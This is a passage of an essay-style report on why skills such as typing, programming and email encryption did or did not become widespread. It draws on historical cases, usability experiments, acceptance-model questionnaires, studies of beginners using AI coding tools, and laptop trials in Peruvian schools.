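Typing and shorthand started out as parts of the same job. A clerk took down a manager's dictated letter in shorthand, a system of quick strokes that can keep pace with speech, and then typed it. The American census, which counted stenographers and typists together, recorded about 5,000 of them in 1880 and about 811,000 in 1930, nearly all of them women by then.

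Schools taught both skills on a large scale. In 1922 about 13 per cent of pupils in American public high schools were taking typing and about 9 per cent shorthand, according to federal surveys. In 1949 the shares were about 22 and 8 per cent. The number of pupils learning shorthand roughly doubled over that period, despite the fall in its share, because high schools had grown so much.

Shorthand therefore survived for at least half a century alongside the dictating machine, which was on sale before 1900. A recording saves the clerk from writing down the speech, but somebody still has to listen to it and type it out, and many managers preferred a person who could ask what they meant. Shorthand declined much further when word processors and then email arrived, because correcting a draft became so easy that managers could type their own instead of dictating. Tape and later digital recorders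 took over most of the remaining uses, such as interviews. Shorthand was no harder to learn than before, but most of the work people had learned it for was gone. It is still used where people need an exact record quickly, as in some British newsrooms.

The same change put a keyboard in front of everyone. In 1960, a person who dictated letters could avoid typing for a whole career. Delegating forty emails a day saves little time, because telling someone else what each reply should say takes nearly as long as writing it. Messages and web searches later brought typing into private life.

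Word processing removed the need for some of the typist's skills, including making carbon copies, correcting mistakes with an eraser and counting spaces to centre a heading. It also lowered the standard people had to reach, since a slow typist who makes mistakes can still produce a clean letter. But the central skill is still finding the keys, on much the same layout as in the 1880s.

Most people now seem to learn to type without a course. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,000 volunteers taking an online typing test for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). The volunteers averaged about 52 words a minute, and those who had taken a typing course were about as fast as those who had not. People who volunteer for a typing test probably type better than average, so their speed is not a reliable estimate for the whole population. The comparison still suggests that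 daily practice can replace formal lessons. People learned to type because they had occasion to, with little help from any simplification of the keyboard.

### BASIC, Logo and HyperCard

If typing was uncommon because most people had no daily need for it, the same may be true of programming. Several attempts to make programming a common skill began by making it easier rather than by giving people a daily need for it.

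Two mathematicians at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, wanted every student to learn to use a computer, including the three-quarters who were not studying science. On most campuses, a student punched a program onto cards, handed them to an operator and might wait until the next day to learn that a comma was missing. Kemeny and Kurtz made two changes. Their time-sharing system let many people use one computer at once from typewriter-like terminals, with replies in seconds. And they designed a small language, BASIC, which first ran in May 1964. This program prints the numbers from 1 to 10 with their squares:

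    10 FOR N = 1 TO 10
    20 PRINT N, N*N
    30 NEXT N
    40 END

Kemeny and Kurtz reported in 1967 that about 2,000 Dartmouth students, or 80 per cent of the three classes that had entered since BASIC began, had written and corrected programs of their own. This is the closest example of mass competence in programming in these histories. But Dartmouth was a selective college, the programs were short, and students had to write them for an introductory mathematics course.

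BASIC later reached homes through the microcomputers of the late 1970s and early 1980s, many of which started up ready to accept BASIC commands. Magazines printed programs for owners to type in. The Interaction Design Foundation's *End-User Development* describes ordinary users as able to create their own applications once these machines arrived, and calls the spreadsheet the first major programming environment for such users.

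Wallace Feurzeig, Seymour Papert and Cynthia Solomon developed Logo, a programming language for children, in Massachusetts from 1967. Its best-known feature is the turtle, a small robot or a shape on the screen that draws as it moves. The command REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90] makes it draw a square. A child who gets a triangle wrong can walk the turtle's path and feel which turn was too small. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert argued that children who programmed this way would learn mathematics naturally and become better at thinking about their own thinking.

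Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested part of that claim in New York in the early 1980s. They followed two classes, of children aged about 8 to 9 and 11 to 12, through a year with Logo, and then asked them to plan an efficient order for a list of classroom chores. The children planned no better than others who had not programmed. Papert objected that such studies treated Logo like a drug whose effect researchers could measure separately from the teaching. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, in which each child programmed for only about 30 hours. But in making it, Papert also conceded that Logo was not enough without good teachers, who are much harder to copy than software.

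HyperCard, which Bill Atkinson wrote at Apple, came free with new Macintosh computers from 1987. Users made "stacks" of cards holding text, pictures and buttons. They could build an address book without any code, then add behaviour in a language close to English, with instructions such as "go to next card". They could also open many stacks made by other people, see how a button worked and copy it. Teachers made lessons with HyperCard, and the makers of the best-selling game *Myst* used it too. In the early 1990s Apple began to charge for the full version, and it stopped selling HyperCard in 2004.

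Enthusiasts for these products claimed both that everyone would program and that everyone should. The Soviet computer scientist Andrei Ershov called programming "the second literacy" in 1981. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, proposed in *Computer Programming for Everybody* (1999) that schools teach programming as widely as reading and writing. The prediction has failed so far, but schools could still be right to teach programming to everyone, since a subject can be worth teaching to people who will seldom use it. The case for teaching it would then rest on benefits like those Pea and Kurland looked for and did not find.

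### Counting the people who program at work

How badly the prediction failed depends on what counts as programming. The most cited American figures come from *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005), which checked the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1995 forecast that 55 million Americans would be doing end-user programming by 2005. Boehm had started from the expected number of computer users and adjusted it using undocumented judgement. A report version of the paper, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, concludes that the 55 million figure estimated the number of business computer users, whether or not they programmed.

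Scaffidi and colleagues replaced the guesswork with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They combined its projections of the 2012 workforce with its survey figures on what people did with computers at work, adjusted for rising computer use, and estimated each group separately.

| American workers, projected for 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| Use a computer at work | 90 million |
| Use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
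| Would describe themselves as programming | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | fewer than 3 million |

The figure of 55 million coincidentally appears again here, this time as the number of people who use spreadsheets or databases, whom the three researchers call *potential* end-user programmers. *End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* later cited the same research less carefully, saying that the United States has between 12 million and 50 million end-user programmers. The upper figure would be right only if every spreadsheet and database user were a programmer, including those who just keep lists. In Spain, about half of spreadsheet users had used the advanced functions, and the same proportion of 55 million would be about 26 million people.

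The estimate of 13 million is also doubtful. It probably relies on a question about programming at work, which IPUMS CPS, an archive of American survey data, lists in five surveys between 1989 and 2003. The question did not define programming, so the estimate may be too high.

At the other extreme, Ko and colleagues define a program as a set of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a device can carry out. By that definition, a rule that files incoming email and a heating schedule are both programs. About 143 million Americans had jobs in 2012, so from 2 to nearly 40 per cent of them were programming, depending on which row of the table is used. The useful figure for mass competence lies between these extremes, well short of half.

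### Four explanations for a minority skill

Difficulty is the most common explanation for why most people don't learn to program, but it has to be measured against what they would get for it. Programming takes effort, and Logo shows that a friendly language does not remove most of it. Still, most students at Dartmouth got through their first programs. Shorthand took months of drill, and hundreds of thousands of clerks learned it because jobs depended on it. Learning to drive also takes effort, and British learners typically need around 45 hours of lessons.

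A driver does most of the learning once, since each trip is much like the last, but programming takes further study for each new kind of task. Somebody who has learned to print a table of squares still has to learn how to read a file of customer records, and then how to send a reminder by email. This makes programming a poor use of time for anyone who would need it only occasionally.

The second explanation, a lack of occasion, fits the other cases best. Women learned to drive when suburbs and jobs made it necessary, and managers learned to type when they began using email. Dartmouth students programmed because a course required it. Most people have never needed to program regularly, the way commuters need to drive. The weakness of this explanation is that people can fail to notice an occasion. Someone who spends every Friday copying figures between two systems may see it as ordinary work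 and not realize that a program could do it.

Ready-made software is a third explanation, and it helps to account for the second. Early microcomputer owners typed in programs partly because there was little to buy. Once one person has written a good accounting program, millions of businesses can copy it at almost no cost. Programming is unusual among these skills because each specialist's success gives everyone else one less reason to learn. The results of driving, photography and typing are harder to reuse. My neighbour's trip to work does not get me to mine, other people's photographs do not show my children, and an email has to say what its sender means.

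If this is right, people should program mainly where their needs are too specific for a ready-made product to meet, and that is roughly what we find. Ko and colleagues give examples such as scientists analysing experiments, actuaries assessing risks and system administrators connecting programs that were not designed to work together. In Spain, most employed people who had written code worked outside the computing industry.

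Access to tools was probably not the main obstacle to learning to program, although some admirers of HyperCard prefer a fourth explanation, that the industry withdrew the tools that were turning users into programmers. HyperCard did disappear, and computers no longer started up in BASIC. But Excel has included a version of BASIC since 1993, and macros were rare even in the two finance departments that McDaid and colleagues studied. Every web browser has been able to run programs since the mid-1990s, and anyone can write one in a plain text editor. If access had been the main obstacle, Excel or the browser should have produced many more programmers.

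Most people seem not to have learned to program mainly because they rarely had a reason to and could get ready-made software instead. The harder programming is, the stronger the reason they seem to need before they try it. Access may also have mattered, since Excel hides its programming language, whereas HyperCard put it one click away from something the user already wanted to change. That could explain why some people never became programmers, but it doesn't explain why so few began when BASIC was the first thing on the screen.

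### Building software by describing it

AI coding tools are a good test of that conclusion because they make programming much less difficult and leave the other causes mostly unchanged. A user describes a program in ordinary language and the tool writes it, a practice often called vibe coding. If difficulty was the main barrier, the number of people who build software should now rise very fast.

Some people without training do build working software this way. Zapier, a company that sells automation tools, surveyed about 800 American employees who had built or deployed something with an AI coding app. According to KRDO, a news site that carried the results, 49 per cent of those with no formal programming background had released four or more tools in the past year, and 54 per cent said that their tools were still in use. Because the survey included only people who had already succeeded in building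 something, it doesn't show how common they are among workers.

All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a 2026 survey by a consumer website, did ask Americans in general. It found that 59 per cent had an idea for an app, tool or website, and that 80 per cent of those, or 47 per cent of everyone asked, would build it if technical skill were no obstacle. Very few had ever built one. This unmet wish to program appears to support the difficulty explanation, but it is easy to say one would build an app, and tools that remove much of the obstacle were already available. The survey doesn't show whether these people didn't know about the tools, had tried and failed, or didn't want the app very much.

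The best data are on people who could already program. Simone Daniotti and colleagues examined more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI to help write around a third of new functions. Less experienced programmers used it most, but only experienced ones became more productive. If that is also true of complete beginners, many will try the tools and fewer will get much from them. The tools have improved a great deal since 2024, though, so the gap may have narrowed.

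None of this shows whether the share of non-programmers who build working software has risen, or by how much. Ordinary surveys may miss such a rise. The European question is whether people have written code in a programming language, and someone who made an app by describing it to a chatbot could truthfully say no. A better question would be whether people had made a program in the last three months, by any means, that they or somebody else still used. Asking it every year would show whether the share was rising and how fast.

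Such tools resemble the Kodak in that the user chooses the subject and somebody or something else does the technical work. But their errors can be harder to notice than a blurred photograph, because a wrong total looks like a correct one. *End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* mentions a school that was £30,000 short because a budget spreadsheet had not added its figures correctly, and a power company, TransAlta, that lost $24 million after a spreadsheet error in a bid. Users still need to be able to check the result, and people who have never programmed have had little practice at that.

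### Cases chosen after the outcome

We can easily find a reason why driving spread because we already know that it did. A historian who looks for a difficult step that somebody removed will find one in any successful technology. To learn whether removing such steps matters, we also need to study technologies that became easier to use and still failed.

Failed attempts to make a technology easier to use leave fewer records than successful ones. Polaroid put Polavision, a home movie system, on sale in 1977. Its cassettes developed their own film in about 90 seconds, so users didn't have to develop it themselves, just as Eastman had spared photographers that step. Polaroid gave up on it within two years. The films were silent and lasted under three minutes, and videotape was about to offer a better way to make home movies. A history of photography that stops at the Kodak and the Brownie would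 give readers no reason to suspect that a product could remove this step and still fail. Dozens of beginners' programming languages from the 1980s must have been forgotten more completely than HyperCard, which people remember because they loved it.

A fairer method would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. American commercial colleges around 1900 taught typing, shorthand, bookkeeping, business handwriting and in some cases telegraphy. A historian could follow each of these subjects and ask why typing became the one that nearly everybody uses. Five subjects are still too few to separate all the possible causes, but they would not have been chosen because of how they turned out.

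Comparisons within a case are more reliable than comparisons between cases, because more stays the same. Britain and the United States had similar cars but different gearboxes. The Kodak and the Brownie were about equally simple, but the Kodak cost 25 times as much. Boys and girls in Missouri lived on the same kind of farm. No comparison in the history of programming holds as much constant, since BASIC, Logo and HyperCard each combined a new language with new machines, new users and a new purpose. The conclusion that having occasion to use a skill mattered more than its difficulty is therefore weaker for programming than for driving.

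## Does ease of use decide uptake? Laboratory tests and questionnaires

Laboratory experiments control for more factors than these histories do. Researchers can give similar people the same task and change only the program or the manual, so they can measure how much easier one version is to learn.

### Nine text editors

Teresa Roberts and Thomas Moran compared nine text-editing programs in *The evaluation of text editors* (1983). They timed experts on basic tasks, such as replacing a word or moving a sentence, and recorded how long the experts spent making and correcting errors. They also measured how quickly novices learned the same tasks, and analysed which more complex tasks each program could do.

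Novices took nearly 20 minutes on average to learn each basic task in TECO, a text editor controlled by typing strings of short commands. In Gypsy, where they pointed at the text with a mouse, they took a little over 4 minutes. Experts took about 49 seconds per task in TECO and 19 in Gypsy, so a program that is easier for beginners can also be quicker for experts. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues report that Roberts had already compared four editors and found TECO slow and hard to learn.

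The easiest editors did not always last. Experts took almost twice as long per task with Emacs as with Gypsy, but many programmers still use Emacs. Gypsy never went on sale, although later word processors adopted its method of cutting and pasting. Programmers edit text all day and can add their own commands to Emacs, so they have more reason than a typist to put up with an editor that is hard to learn at first.

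Beginners may also prefer a program that does less. Shneiderman, Hill and colleagues (1983), in *An empirical comparison of two PLATO text editors*, taught 14 programmers and 14 non-programmers either an editor with 8 commands or one with 15. The non-programmers preferred the editor with 8 commands, but it also came with three screens of help instead of one, so the number of commands may not have been the reason.

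### Learning a word processor

John Carroll, a psychologist at IBM, watched office workers learn word processing and found that much of their trouble came from choosing functions they did not need. For *Training wheels in a user interface* (1984), Carroll and Caroline Carrithers changed a commercial word processor to block beginners' most common errors. People who started with this version learned substantially faster and did better on a test of understanding. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version blocked. Carroll and Carrithers report in *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* that the approach helped both people who followed a book and people who learned by doing.

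Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987), in *The Minimal Manual*, changed the instructions for IBM's Displaywriter but not the program itself. Learners using the commercial manual created their first document on page 70, while those using the new one typed a letter on page 7. The minimal manual had 45 pages, less than a quarter of the commercial manual's length. It had no previews, reviews or index, but it explained how to recover from common mistakes. It also used typists' own vocabulary, since someone who wanted to remove a blank line would not think to look up "carrier return control character".

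In the first of two experiments, 19 people, most of them secretaries, spent up to three days in a mock office where the phones rang and memos arrived for typing. Each studied one of the manuals and had eight tasks to do, from writing a one-page letter to copying a program disk. Those with the minimal manual spent about 10 hours learning, 40 per cent less than the others, and completed 2.7 times as many parts of the tasks. Some of the others ran out of time before the advanced tasks, but even on the first three tasks, the minimal manual's users completed 50 per cent more.

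In the second experiment, 32 people each spent five hours at the machine with an observer beside them. Half were told to study first, and half to start on the tasks at once.

| Average number of subtasks completed | Minimal manual | Commercial manual |
|---|---|---|
| Studied first | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Started at once | 13.6 | 11.0 |

People who started the tasks at once did better with either manual, but they had all five hours for the tasks, while the others had only two. In the fairer comparison, between the two manuals, people with the minimal manual completed 58 per cent more subtasks on average. They also made 20 per cent fewer errors, though this difference could have been due to chance.

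Learning was hard even with good instructions. The 32 people spent an average of 145 minutes, almost half their time, recovering from errors. Three others became so frustrated that they asked to leave, and the researchers replaced them. The results therefore leave out people who gave up, although they also affect uptake.

### Starting work before learning

One learner told Carroll's team, "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything." In *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson argued that this attitude is sensible but has a drawback. People learn a program to get work done, so they start the work before they have learned much. Once they have a method that works, they keep it, even if a better one would soon save them more effort than it took to learn. They also rely on what they already know, so a typist may press the space bar to move along a line, as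 on a typewriter, and push the existing words out of place.

Suppose a secretary spends three minutes a day typing the date at the top of every page of a daily report, and would need 20 minutes to learn how to make the program do it. On any single day, typing is quicker than learning, but by the end of the seventh day the lesson would have saved more time than it took. In Blackwell's account of automation, a person who weighs up all the future savings should learn. Carroll and Rosson argue that people often don't take the time to learn when they have a report due that afternoon.

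Making a program easy to start can increase breadth of use without doing much for depth. The minimal manual provides some evidence of this. Each chapter ended with an open-ended exercise, and most learners tried the exercises for the first four topics, but very few tried any later ones. Jennifer, the accountant in Nardi and Miller's interviews, still had a basic gap in her skills after about five years with spreadsheets.

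### Sending a secret by email

Carroll's learners could make mistakes and try again. Email encryption scrambles a message so that only the recipient can read it, and a single mistake can reveal its contents. PGP, a well-known encryption program, gives each user a public key and a private key, which are long codes stored in files. Anybody can use your public key to scramble a message to you, and only your private key can unscramble it. To write to a friend, you need the friend's public key, not your own.

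In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by ordinary standards, with clear buttons and menus. They asked twelve experienced email users to play political campaign volunteers and send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues in an encrypted email with a digital signature, which proves who sent it. The participants had 90 minutes and the manuals.

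Four of the twelve succeeded, two of them only after fairly explicit hints from a tester who posed as their colleagues. Seven people at first encrypted the message with only their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Another made a new pair of keys for each colleague. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted while exploring the program, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically.

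Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs to be designed differently from other software. People mainly want to send an email, and are happy to assume that the security is working. The program cannot easily warn them of a mistake, because it cannot detect whom they mean to trust. Learning by trial and error suits a word processor, but it is dangerous when one error can expose a secret.

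Later versions did no better in tests.

| Test | Software | Participants | Sent a correctly encrypted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitten and Tygar, 1999 | PGP 5.0 | 12 people | 4 |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2006 | PGP 9 | 6 people | 0 |
| Ruoti and colleagues, 2015 | Mailvelope | 10 pairs | 1 pair |

Sheng, Broderick and colleagues (2006), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, ran a small pilot with a version of PGP that did much of the work in the background. All six participants could read encrypted messages, because PGP decrypted them automatically, but none managed to send one. The program didn't show them, as they wrote, whether it would encrypt the message, and they kept using the buttons for a different encryption system in their email program. Hiding the work helped when users had nothing to decide, but it confused them when they had a choice to make.

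In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Pairs of friends, all university students, had to exchange tax details. Only one pair succeeded, taking the full 45 minutes, and one of them had already learned about public keys. In seven pairs, someone encrypted a message with their own key, the same mistake participants made in 1999. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

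The three results in the table show that sixteen years of development had not made PGP easy. They do not show that the software got worse, because the tasks and time limits differed and the groups were so small that all three results would be unsurprising if one person or pair in five could succeed with any of the programs.

### How much of the problem was difficulty?

Very few people encrypt their email. Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, analysed the email records of 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46 per cent had ever used PGP or its rival S/MIME, even to sign a message. Of the 81.6 million emails, 0.06 per cent were encrypted.

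This seems to be what the laboratory tests predict, but another of the study's figures suggests that difficulty may not be the only obstacle. S/MIME users who had already exchanged the certificates they needed encrypted an average of only 3.36 per cent of their emails to each other, even though they had got past the step that defeated most of the laboratory participants. Some difficulty remained, since people who read their email in several programs encrypted less. But they may also have thought that a message about a seminar room, for example, did not need to be secret.

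Boing Boing's *Why don't people use secure internet tools?* (2017) summarises in-depth interviews in which difficulty was not the main obstacle to using secure messaging tools. Interviewees said that their friends were on other apps, the apps could not exchange messages with each other, and voice calls were poor quality.

### Switched on for a billion people

On 5 April 2016, WhatsApp switched on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message. WhatsApp told users in its announcement, *end-to-end encryption*, that they didn't "have to do a thing" beyond using the latest version of the app. The makers of Signal, a smaller messaging app, had developed the method. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) describes a year of work to add it to every version of WhatsApp, including those for old Nokia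 and BlackBerry phones. WhatsApp has since passed three billion monthly users.

The software now creates the keys, fetches those of the user's contacts and applies the right one to each message. As with the Kodak, users no longer had to do the hard part themselves. Unlike Kodak's customers, WhatsApp's users did not have to buy a new product, and they already had people to write to because they had joined to chat with friends.

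Instagram, which Meta also owns, shows what can happen when encryption is not the default. It offered encryption only in some areas, and users had to turn it on for each chat. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, this took four steps that few people knew about. Meta withdrew the option in May 2026. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* reports the company's explanation that "very few people" had chosen it. Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that the design made low use predictable, and that low use is weak evidence of what people wanted.

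Sifaoui is right that a count of people who opt in is a poor measure of demand, but so is a count of people who leave a default alone. Jumali (2026) reports in *Bos Instagram Akui Fitur Keselamatan Remaja Sepi Peminat* that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature before it became automatic in 2024. Some of the rest had probably never found the setting, and others presumably didn't want an app to interrupt them. Switching the feature on by default would reach both groups. To separate effort from demand, a company could show randomly chosen users a single question, with yes and no equally prominent, and count the answers.

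Defaults also work only where one setting suits nearly everyone. WhatsApp can encrypt every message in the same way, whatever its content, but a spreadsheet cannot supply the right formula by default, because the formula depends on what the user wants to know.

### Checking who is at the other end

Automatic encryption still relies on the company's server to supply a friend's public key when you first write to them. If the company, or someone who controlled its server, supplied a false key, they could read the messages and pass them on without either of you noticing. To rule this out, you and your friend can compare a "safety number" on your screens or scan a code from each other's phones.

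*Sounds Good?* (2024), a paper on exchanging contact details in groups, reports that people almost never do this and that most do not know that the default leaves the gap. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues tested whether computer science students using Signal could detect such an attack. Even in this group, 21 of 28 failed to verify the other person's key, according to *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (2021).

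Instruction helps a great deal. *Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. When the researchers only warned them that someone might intercept their messages, 14 per cent found and completed the apps' check against interception. In a second phase, the researchers also explained why the check mattered, and 79 per cent found and completed it. It took them about 11 minutes, which Vaziripour and colleagues call excessively long in *Action Needed!*.

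People who can do the check may not keep doing it. *SOAP* (2024), a proposal for automating most of the work, cites a study in which only about half of the participants said they would do it again, even after hearing why it mattered. Their reluctance may be reasonable, since few people have enemies who could tamper with WhatsApp's servers, and encryption without the check still protects them from anyone who only listens in. A journalist with a secret source has more reason to spend the 11 minutes, but would not have learned how to do the check from years of ordinary use of the app.

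### Asking people whether a program is useful

Research on uptake uses questionnaires far more often than laboratory tasks. The most influential questionnaire comes from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. It has two main scales of six statements each. On the usefulness scale, people rate how likely a program is to help them, for example, finish tasks more quickly or do their job better. On the ease-of-use scale, they rate how likely they are to find it easy to learn the program or get it to do what they want. The model predicts that people with higher scores will intend to use the program more, and will then do so.

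Davis tested the scales on 112 IBM employees, who rated an email system and a text editor, and on 40 business students, who rated two graphics programs after trying them for about an hour. Among the employees, the amount they said they used the programs had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the students, who predicted their future use, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. Once Davis allowed for usefulness, ease of use added little to the prediction of use. People put up with some difficulty in a program they need, but ease of use cannot make up for a lack of usefulness.

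Later studies mostly agree. William King and Jun He combined 88 of them in *A Meta-Analysis of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2006). Their estimates, on a standard scale, were:

- usefulness to intention: 0.51
- ease of use to intention, directly: 0.19
- ease of use to usefulness: 0.48

In this model, ease of use also has an indirect effect through usefulness, perhaps because a program that takes less effort leaves more time for the job. This indirect effect is 0.48 × 0.51, or about 0.24, which brings the total effect of ease to 0.43. Ease therefore matters almost as much as usefulness if the model has the causes in the right order. But the causes may run the other way, since people who find a program useful practise more and so come to find it easy.

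Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged this model with seven others in 2003, in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*. They called the result the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology", or UTAUT. It predicts people's intention to use a system from expected performance, expected effort and social influence (whether people who matter to them think they should use it). Intention and practical conditions, such as having equipment and help, then predict use. UTAUT accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in intentions, but only after the researchers let the effects vary with age, sex, experience and whether use was voluntary, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. Expected effort affected intentions just after training but stopped mattering within months.

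An older review, Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein's *Innovation Characteristics and Innovation Adoption-Implementation* (1982), looked beyond software and examined 75 studies of innovations. Of the many attributes that researchers had tried, only three were consistently related to adoption. Relative advantage and compatibility were associated with more adoption, and complexity with less. All three are among the five attributes on Rogers's list. The support for his list is weaker than it looks, because many of the studies asked people to rate an innovation after they had adopted or rejected it, when they had reason to justify their choice.

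### What people say and what the computer records

The same problem affects much of the research on technology acceptance. Someone who likes a program may agree with every favourable statement about it and also say that they use it a lot. If both answers come from one questionnaire, the correlation between them partly measures this general attitude. Davis's students, for example, rated a program as useful and predicted their own use of it in the same sitting.

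Predictions become less accurate over longer periods. In another study from 1989, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw gave 107 business students an hour's introduction to a word processor. The students' intentions that day correlated at only 0.35 with how much they reported using it 14 weeks later, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. By the end of the 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in their intentions, and the small effect of ease of use had faded. The students could use the program for their coursework, so they had access and a reason to write.

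*Measuring System Usage* (1995), by Detmar Straub, Moez Limayem and Elena Karahanna-Evaristo, compared how much 458 users of a company's voicemail system said they used it with the system's logs. Usefulness and ease of use were related to reported use, but only weakly to logged use. The two measures of use were not closely related to each other. Logs have faults too, since they count a long message and a forgotten open line alike, but the user's opinion of the program does not bias them.

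Some results hold up when researchers measure use directly instead of relying on people's reports. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use from system logs, and UTAUT still accounted for about half of the variation in it. Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed 79 studies in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?* (2010) and found that intention was usually related to actual use, while usefulness and ease of use were less reliable predictors. The questionnaires therefore do predict behaviour to some extent, but less than the correlations with reported use suggest.

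Most of these studies also leave out the people who matter most for mass adoption, such as the shop manager who never opens a spreadsheet. The participants are employees whose company has bought a program, or students who have just had a lesson in it.

A more basic limitation for the question of mass competence is that a typical acceptance study doesn't require participants to show they can use the technology. The ease-of-use scale measures their confidence. The volunteer who thought PGP had encrypted the itinerary by itself might well have given it a high score. Carroll's tests measured what people could produce, but not what they did later at work. Very few studies have measured ease, later use and competence in the same people.

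### Beginners with AI

Generative AI lets people ask for a result in ordinary language, so it should help most where unfamiliar commands were the obstacle. The consulting firm BCG tested this on more than 480 of its own consultants in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (2024). One task was to write a program to clean and merge datasets. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 86 per cent of the average for the firm's data scientists, 49 percentage points more than those without it. Even ChatGPT users who had never written code reached 84 per cent.

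The beginners made a large gain on a task that most of them could not have done well without ChatGPT. But the consultants who had used it did no better than the others on a later test of coding knowledge, so they had completed the task without learning to do it alone. The participants were also highly educated and used to defining problems, and the firm that ran the test sells advice on AI.

Children in a longer experiment did learn. In *Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 45 short programming tasks. Half could use Codex, an early AI model for writing code. Those with Codex scored 1.8 times as high on the tasks as the others and were no worse at changing code by hand. A week later, without the AI, they still did at least as well. The children had a structured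 course and had to modify a program themselves after each task. The consultants had no such practice, which may explain the different result.

Asking in ordinary language is also a skill. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), Sydney Nguyen and colleagues asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe problems to an AI model. The problems were at the students' level, and the software automatically showed them whether the resulting program was correct. Many still struggled to write a description that worked or to improve one that had failed.

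Outside a laboratory, people seldom get confirmation that a program is correct. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Some of them trusted an insecure result, like the one volunteer who never noticed that the itinerary had gone out unencrypted.

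All four tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models understand vague requests much better and make fewer errors, so beginners would now complete more of these tasks. It is less clear whether beginners would judge the results better, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare. Researchers could test this by giving beginners a budget spreadsheet from a current model, with one wrong formula planted, and asking whether they would send it to their manager.

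## Trials and programmes that supplied machines, training or support

In a field trial, some participants, usually chosen at random, receive a machine, a lesson or a payment. Researchers can then follow everyone in the trial for months or years, whereas a laboratory test ends when its participants go home.

### Laptops for Peruvian schoolchildren

One Laptop per Child, an initiative that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop called the XO for children in poor countries. Peru bought 902,000 of them, more than any other country. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, followed 531 rural primary schools for ten years. The programme's planners had randomly chosen 296 of them to receive a laptop for every pupil in 2009. The other 235, the comparison schools, began to receive some laptops in 2011 and had about four for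 every ten pupils by 2019, so in later years the trial compares schools with many laptops to schools with few.

Computer use rose more at home than in the classroom. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, pupils in the programme were 20 percentage points more likely than those in comparison schools to have used an XO laptop at home the day before. Teachers in the programme reported using computers for 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in comparison schools, but this difference could have been due to chance.

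The pupils' skill at using an XO also improved by 0.41 standard deviations, a gain that would lift an average pupil above about 66 per cent of the comparison group. The pupils' skill with ordinary computers rose by 0.17 standard deviations, which was on the edge of statistical significance, and their internet skills did not improve. Almost none of the schools had an internet connection when the programme began.

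School results did not improve. Tests of second-grade pupils up to 2016 rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point, from about 87 per cent. The 2024 paper also found signs that fewer pupils finished primary school on time, but a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), describes that estimate as too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Pupils in the programme were as likely as others to finish primary and secondary school and to enter university.

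One explanation is that the teachers had too little help. They were meant to take a 40-hour course on the laptops, and by 2013 about 63 per cent had received some training, compared with 28 per cent in the other schools. On average, they were no better with computers than teachers in the other schools. The training could still have helped, since only about 35 in every 100 teachers received training they would otherwise have missed, and a benefit to that group could easily be hidden in the average for all the teachers.

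An earlier trial covered 318 other Peruvian schools for 15 months. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) report in *Technology and Child Development* that the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but test scores did not improve in that trial either. The long follow-up makes it harder to argue that schools just needed more time.

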